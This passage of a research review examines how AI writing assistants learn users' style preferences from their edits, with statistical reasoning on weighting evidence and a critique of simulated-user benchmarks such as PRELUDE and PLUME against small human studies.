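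PRISM also shows why a count of choices can mislead. Its users supplied a median of 22 pairs but only five conversations, so many of the pairs concern the same topic. Ten edits to one email thread likewise provide less evidence than one edit to each of ten unrelated emails, so an assistant that sets n to 10 for the thread in the shrinkage formula will become confident too soon.

SynthesizeMe and the low-rank methods learn from choices between two complete answers, mostly in chatbot conversations, and their experiments did not use edits. A developer could treat the edited text as preferred and the draft as rejected. But the two often share most of their words, so a broad component such as formality may score them almost equally, and the pair would then hardly change the user's weights. Low-rank rewards also can't represent a preference that few other users share. They might quickly learn that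 someone prefers short, informal messages, but they will have no component for replacing "cozy" with "comfortable." It would make sense to keep such habits in a written description and use the shared components for broad preferences.

### How a wrong preference confirms itself

The calculations so far treat edits as independent observations of the user, but edits also depend on the drafts, which the assistant writes. If the assistant wrongly infers that the user likes bullet points, its next drafts will have them, and a user who is anchored by the draft or short of time may leave them in. CIPHER's rule would then count the wrong inference as confirmed.

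A better rule would account for how often users leave in features they don't want. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that a user likes bullet points. A user who likes them leaves them in 95% of the time, and one who doesn't leaves them in 70% of the time. Each time the bullet points survive, the odds that the user likes them should rise by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. After five such drafts, the odds are 4.6 to 1. If the user then removes the bullet points once, the odds should fall by a factor of 0.30/0.05, or 6, to 0.77 to 1. The assistant should now think it slightly more likely that the user dislikes bullet points, though a simple count would still favor them five to one. The percentages are invented, but whenever users remove unwanted features only some of the time, a removal deserves much more weight than a survival.

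Other users' data can contain the same error. If everyone edits drafts that average 24 words a sentence and most people change only part of what they dislike, the average of all the edited texts will also be too close to 24. Shrinking a user's estimate toward that average then pulls it toward the machine's style. An average of texts that people wrote without help would be safer.

### Preferences that change

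If an assistant never discards the preferences it has learned, it will eventually keep some that its user no longer has. Gao and colleagues note that tastes may change, but they kept each of their simulated user's preferences fixed for all 200 rounds. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that academic researchers still lacked large-scale data on real people who return to a system over hundreds of conversations.

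The usual remedy for outdated evidence is to give older edits less weight. If an assistant multiplies the weight of every past edit by 0.9 each time a new one arrives, an edit loses half its weight after about seven more edits. But the weighted average can never be more reliable than a plain average of 19 edits, so in the sentence-length example the weight on the user's own mean stays below 19/23, or 0.83. With a factor of 0.7, an edit loses half its weight after only two more, and the assistant adapts much faster. However many edits the user makes, though, the average is then never worth more than about six of them, and the user's own mean gets a weight of at most 0.59, which again is hardest on unusual writers.

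Learned preferences should also fade separately in each context. Otherwise, a hundred routine emails would erase what the assistant learned from the one condolence letter its user wrote last year.

Forgetting preferences that new edits don't support can also discard correct ones. Once an assistant has learned to leave out openings such as "I am writing to let you know," the user no longer has to delete them. Without new edits to support the preference, the assistant forgets it and the openings return. Counting unedited drafts as support would prevent this, but it would also preserve wrong preferences.

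### Getting better evidence

One way to learn more from a few edits is to vary the drafts. If an assistant is unsure whether a user likes bullet points, it can use them in some drafts and write paragraphs in others. A user who converts the paragraphs to bullet points clearly prefers bullet points. If the user leaves both kinds of draft alone, they probably don't care much, which the assistant could not have learned by using bullet points every time. Some drafts will be worse than the assistant could have made them, so it should experiment only where it is uncertain and a poor draft would do little harm.

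The assistant can also ask the user to choose between two answers. PReF picks the pair for which the weights that still seem plausible predict the most different preferences. In the email about the late report, the user's edit was consistent with both a preference for brevity and a dislike of openings that announce what follows. An assistant could offer "Just to let you know: Thursday." and "The report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late." The first is shorter but has the opening, so the user's choice would help distinguish the two explanations. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

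Each question interrupts the user, so the assistant needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Predictions given a 90% probability should be right nine times out of ten. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 2.7 percentage points for VRF, compared with 8.4 for the model that treated all users alike. An assistant with reliable probabilities could ask only when the probability is close to 50%.

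Finally, users can read what the assistant has learned and correct it. This is simple with a written description, and it may be possible with shared components, since GPT-4 gave some of PReF's components sensible labels such as "Informal vs. Formal." But people may not be good at describing their tastes from scratch. PRISM participants had written their own instructions for a language model, and answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten, although language models, not the participants, made the choices and judged the answers. Correcting a description is probably easier than writing one, because a user who would never think to mention bullet points can see at once that "prefers bullet points" is wrong. The assistant should also discount the edits that led to the mistake, or it may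 infer the same preference from them again.

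## Measuring success with simulated users and with people

Only the user can say for certain whether an assistant has learned their taste, but in most experiments so far, a language model has simulated the user. One reason is the time a person would need. Gao and colleagues compared 12 versions of their methods on two tasks, running each version three times on 200 documents per task. The simulated user had to read 14,400 drafts and revise the unsatisfactory ones, which would take a person 480 hours at two minutes a draft. That person would also have to revise a dozen summaries of the same article without remembering the earlier ones.

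Researchers also know a simulated user's true preference, because they write it themselves. They can compare an inferred description with the true one, and they can run an oracle agent to see how much editing is avoidable. Neither is possible with a real person, whose full preference nobody has written down. Misra and colleagues later used simulated users too, testing their training methods on the same two tasks.

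### How the simulated user works

In Gao's experiments, GPT-4 simulates the user in two stages. It first receives the source document, the draft and the latent preference, and answers yes or no to whether the draft suits a person who likes that style. If it answers yes, the draft stands and no edits are counted. If it answers no, it receives a second prompt containing the draft, the preference and an instruction to revise.

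The researchers added the yes-or-no stage because GPT-4, when they had it edit directly, changed every draft, including those that already satisfied the preference. Gröner and Chiou saw the same tendency in GPT-4o. One summary for young children already greeted the "awesome explorers of the digital world," but the simulated user rewrote nearly all of it, starting with a new greeting to "little adventurers of the digital playground."

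Because of this check, a small difference in a draft's wording could change the cost a lot. Suppose a draft meets three of a user's four preferences and a full revision would change 150 tokens. The cost is 0 if GPT-4 answers yes and 150 if it answers no. The share of drafts that passed the check rose only slightly over the 200 rounds, so most of CIPHER's reduction in cost seems to have come from smaller revisions.

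The set-up assumes that a person's taste fits into a short phrase, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief," which guarantees that there is a short description for the method to find. GPT-4 also both simulates the user and writes the drafts, so the user and the assistant probably agree on what "skillful foreshadowing" means, while two people might not.

The simulated user also reads every draft and revises the two-hundredth as thoroughly as the first. It has no private knowledge to add. The revision prompt leaves out even the source document, so GPT-4 could not restore a missing fact, whereas the clinicians in Jeong's study often added information that the drafting model had never received.

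The choice of model also matters. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the summary task with GPT-4o as the user, drafts written without any learning needed an average of 108 tokens of editing, compared with 241 in the original experiment. The oracle's drafts needed 1 token instead of 33. Other details of the two experiments differed, so the new user was not necessarily more lenient, but total edit distances from different simulations clearly can't be compared.

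### Problems with the benchmark, and PLUME

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues criticize PRELUDE's invented preferences for being overlapping and uneven. Four of the five preferences for summaries include "short," "brief" or "concise," so an assistant could reduce editing just by writing less, without working out which style belongs to which kind of document. One preference has six parts, while another amounts to a question-and-answer format.

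Some parts of a user's preference describe what any current language model tries to do anyway, such as write a "clear" email. On a scale from −2 to 2, emails written with no knowledge of the user scored 0.86 for following the user's preference, and emails written with the true preference scored only 1.57, so there was not much left for an assistant to learn.

Their objection to the editing procedure is more serious, I think it is fair to say, than any complaint about wording.

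Once the simulated user accepts a draft, the edit cost is zero, whether the draft meets 65% of the preference or all of it. A method that has learned just enough to pass therefore gets the same score as one that has learned everything. The drafts also influence the user, as in the hot dog summary that kept its question-and-answer format.

PLUME, their replacement, keeps the summaries and emails but has the user and the assistant write separately. Each preference has four parts, chosen so that they don't overlap and a model won't satisfy them by default. For one kind of email, for example, the user wants blatant sarcasm, hyperbole, an informal tone and the third person.

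Its main score, the *component match*, has a language model rate how clearly a text shows each of the k parts of the true preference, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for a clear match, and takes the average:

component match = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

An email that is clearly sarcastic (2), somewhat hyperbolic (1), clearly informal (2) and written in the first person (−2) would score 0.75. Unlike the yes-or-no check, this score gives credit for each part the assistant gets right.

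PLUME makes differences between methods easier to measure, but its simulated users are even less like real people. One of them wants encyclopedia articles summarized as rhyming screenplays with modern slang and as many semicolons as possible. A method that detects such obvious preferences may still miss a subtle one, such as preferring "comfortable" to "cozy."

### Which score follows the quality of what was learned

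A good score should improve as the assistant's description of the user improves. To test this, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave each possible subset of the parts of a true preference, from none to all, to a separate assistant as its description of the user. A preference with four parts yields 16 assistants. Each completed its task five times. A language model rated how similar each description was to the full preference, and the researchers correlated these ratings with several scores for the resulting texts.

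The table shows the correlations over both tasks. Edit distance should fall as descriptions improve, so a correlation close to −1 is good for that measure.

| Score for the text | PRELUDE, user edits the draft | PRELUDE, user writes from scratch | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Edit distance divided by length | −0.42 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Component match | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

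When the user edited the draft, edit distance tracked the quality of the description about as well as component match did. It did much worse when the user wrote a separate text, which is unsurprising because two writers can follow the same instruction in different words. In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence. The first haiku was 17 tokens away from the second and 16 from the plain sentence. This is a good reason not to use edit distance on texts written independently, but weaker evidence against using it on actual edits.

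When the user wrote from scratch instead of editing, the correlation for component match rose only from 0.42 to 0.46. It rose to 0.73 with PLUME's new preferences, so the preferences account for more of the increase than removing the edits does.

GPT-4o also produced both sets of ratings behind the 0.73, one for the descriptions and one for the texts, and it simulated the user. Any quirk in how it models the style of a podcast could therefore affect all three. Its ratings were not perfectly consistent either, averaging 3.87 out of 4 for similarity when the description was the true preference itself.

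Simply counting the characters in the description worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.71 with component match. Every description in this test was part of the true preference, so longer ones were nearly always better. No assistant received a false preference, such as the bullet points that CIPHER wrongly attributed to its user. The correlation of 0.73 therefore shows that texts improve as an assistant learns more of a preference, but not that the score would detect when an assistant had learned something wrong.

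### Small checks with people

Gao and colleagues ran two checks of CIPHER's summaries with people from their personal network. In one, seven judges read 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority vote decided each pair. CIPHER beat the in-context learning baseline in 11 pairs (73.3%). If the two methods were equally good, CIPHER would win at least 11 about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

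The judges also compared CIPHER with the oracle agent, which won most of the 15 pairs. The paper gives CIPHER's win rate as 23.7%, which is impossible with 15 pairs, since three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%. The figure is probably a misprint for 26.7% and is worth checking against the published conference version before citing.

For the other check, three people revised 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the oracle, without knowing which was which. The total edit distance, averaged over the three editors, was 211 tokens for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's unchanged.

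Those percentages are consistent with ten summaries from each method. If that is the number, people changed about 21 tokens in each of CIPHER's summaries and 10 in each of the oracle's. In the main experiment, GPT-4 changed an average of 165 and 33. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to have edited far less than GPT-4 did, with a smaller gap between the two methods. The human editors never saw drafts from an assistant that had learned nothing, so this check can't show that CIPHER saved them any work.

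In both checks, the researchers gave people a style preference to judge by. A judge who disliked emojis still had to favor the summary with emojis if the assigned preference called for them. The results show that people, like GPT-4, can recognize a named style in CIPHER's output, but not that CIPHER can learn what one of these people likes.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had 16 people compare texts written for PLUME's invented preferences. The combination of PROSE and past examples beat CIPHER 91.8% of the time, which agrees with the language model's scores. CIPHER was at a disadvantage, though, because it was designed to learn from edits but had to learn from texts the user wrote independently.

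### The same experiment with a model and with people

Gröner and Chiou tested the simulation itself by running a similar experiment first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. In the simulation, GPT-4o summarized 20 Wikipedia articles and then, acting as the user, revised each summary for one of four audiences: young children, high school students, managers or young adults on social media. The simulation compared three versions of the assistant. One learned from five past drafts and edits, another kept a running list of preferences, and the third learned nothing.

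They measured the similarity between draft and edit mainly with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each token in one text with the token closest in meaning in the other. Identical texts score 1. In this experiment, BERTScore gave nearly the same information as edit distance, with a correlation of −0.99 in the simulation and −0.92 among people.

Both learning methods significantly outperformed the baseline early on (p < 0.001), but neither improved significantly between the second article and the last (p = 0.43 for examples and 0.40 for the running list). For simulated managers, the assistant that learned nothing did about as well as the others. GPT-4o's ordinary summary was apparently close to what its simulated managers preferred, but real managers might prefer something different.

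For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 76 people, 60 through Prolific and 16 from a student pool. They asked each person to revise ten summaries for either children or busy managers. The draft was already in the text box, and the researchers told participants not to spend too long on any one summary. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Of the remaining 30, 9 were in the baseline group, 13 in the past-examples group and 8 in the running-list group.

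The running list improved significantly between the first summary and the last (p = 0.003), but the baseline (p = 0.29) and past examples (p = 0.31) did not. The running list's eight users mostly cut sentences, so its gain may reflect how they edited more than what the assistant learned.

One participant in that group, writing for children, revised a summary about NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool. They kept "AI-driven" and "podcast-like format," deleted most of the rest, left one sentence ungrammatical and omitted the open question that the instructions required. From these edits, the model inferred eleven preferences, including the active voice and a lack of imagery, but none about writing for children. An assistant that followed these preferences would copy a hurried participant's shortcuts.

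Other participants put more effort into their edits. In the last round, one participant whose assistant used the examples method turned a summary about an emoji-only chat app into a chatty story and added 13 emojis. The assistant had not written in that voice, even though its prompt included several of this person's earlier edits.

The edited summaries for children show how different the simulated users were:

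| Edited summaries for children | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o wrote nearly twice as much, in easier language. Part of the vocabulary difference is due to length, because longer texts repeat more words. For managers, the differences were much smaller. Gröner and Chiou conclude that GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which would make its preferences easier to infer.

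Before editing, participants also rated how well each summary suited its audience, from 0 to 100. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the BERTScore between draft and edit, and −0.32 with edit distance. Similarity as measured by BERTScore therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings.

### How much the human experiment can support

Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the people who finished, including everyone who left the first summary unchanged. An unchanged summary gets a perfect score, so this rule lowers the average for the first round but not necessarily for the last. That makes every group more likely to show improvement, and could account for some of the running list's gain.

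When the researchers added those 16 people back, the running list was again the only method with a significant improvement. They report p = 0.002, but their test statistic of 2.24 with 14 degrees of freedom corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.02, which is still significant but by a smaller margin.

The running list also made people wait longer for each summary, and exclusions affected that group most. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the people who remained cared less about the task. General fatigue seems a less likely explanation, because participants in the baseline group did not edit less toward the end.

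They conclude that the learning methods gave people no benefit, contrary to the simulation, but the data support only a weaker claim. With 13 people, a test of this kind reliably detects only improvements of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from past examples. The evidence that GPT-4o edits differently from people is much stronger, because it comes from 130 human edits and 180 simulated ones for the same audience, although only 13 people made the human edits.

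Gröner and Chiou also cite research in which simulations often got the direction of an effect right but not its size, and a study in which GPT-4 failed to reproduce one person's answers to psychological questionnaires even when given extensive biographical information. If these findings hold for writing, simulated users are a reasonable way to rule out methods that clearly don't work, but a poor way to estimate how much editing a method will save a real person.

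### What edit distance misses

Edit distance measures only the changes a user makes to a draft, so it leaves out the time spent reading it. Suppose one assistant writes a 300-word email and another writes a 100-word email that would do just as well, and the user sends both unchanged. Both have an edit distance of zero, but at 240 words a minute, the first takes 75 seconds to check and the second takes 25. Over hundreds of emails, that difference adds up to hours.

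It also misses whether the user is happy with the result, as the weak correlation with people's ratings suggests.

It also does not measure whether the text still feels like the user's own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied this in *Who Owns the Text?* with 176 people recruited through Prolific. Each wrote an email without help, a project proposal with a language model's suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma," a model presented as a writing coach. Suggestions appeared only on request, one sentence at a time, and the writer could accept or ignore them.

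GPT-4o extracted five traits, such as tone and formality, from a sample of earlier writing by each of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The suggestions these participants received followed those traits. After each task, everyone answered four questions about ownership, responsibility and their personal and emotional connection to the text. Their answers were averaged into a score from 1 to 7.

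People's sense of ownership over the text was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unassisted email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The assistant may not be responsible for the whole drop, because people may feel less attached to proposals than to emails. The effect of personalization is easier to interpret because both halves of the sample did the same tasks. Personalization raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of the final text that came from suggestions by about five percentage points.

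Personalization had no significant effect on the number of edits, participants' reported workload or the rated quality of the texts, so a study that measured only those would have found no benefit.

The result still needs a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues asked only the personalized group for a writing sample, and providing one might have made those participants feel more invested. Giving some participants suggestions in another person's style would have shown whether matching their own style mattered. The study also lasted only one session, and the system learned from a writing sample rather than from edits.

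A good evaluation would record both feelings of ownership and measures of style, since neither can replace the other. Baumler's participants recognized their own style in edited texts that still measured closer to machine writing.

### A more convincing test

A convincing test would follow people for several weeks as they use an assistant for their own emails and reports. Because the work would be their own, they would have a reason to edit carefully and would have information the assistant lacked. Several weeks would also be long enough for the novelty to wear off and for new topics and recipients to come up.

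Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three assistants. One would learn nothing, one would learn from the person's own edits, and one would use preferences learned from somebody else's. If the last two did equally well, any improvement over the first would come from a better general style, not personalization. All three should respond equally fast, so that people don't avoid one because of a delay like the one in Gröner and Chiou's experiment.

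Everyone would start with a week on the ordinary assistant. People differ widely in how much they edit (the physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%), so it makes sense to compare each person with their own first week. The analysis should include everyone who was assigned an assistant, even those who give up on their version or stop editing its drafts, because those outcomes are part of the result.

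Besides edit distance, the researchers would record the time from opening a draft to sending it, and separate edits made for taste from corrections of fact. They would ask users how satisfied they were with a text and how much it felt like their own, soon after sending it and again some days later. Users would occasionally write a text without a draft from the assistant, which would help show whether the assistant had moved toward the user's style or the user toward the assistant's.

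Occasionally, the assistant would also offer two unlabeled drafts for the same request, one personalized and one ordinary, in random order. The user would pick one before editing it. This comparison doesn't depend on how patient the user is with corrections, and it uses a request the user actually needs to answer.

It would take about 194 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% for the personalized drafts. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the number has to grow by a factor of

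1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten choices each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the comparison needs about 370 choices from 37 people. Comparing the three assistants on editing time or ownership would probably take more people, because those measures vary so much from one user to the next. Simulated users could reduce the expense by eliminating weak methods beforehand, which is how Gröner and Chiou used theirs to plan the experiment with people.
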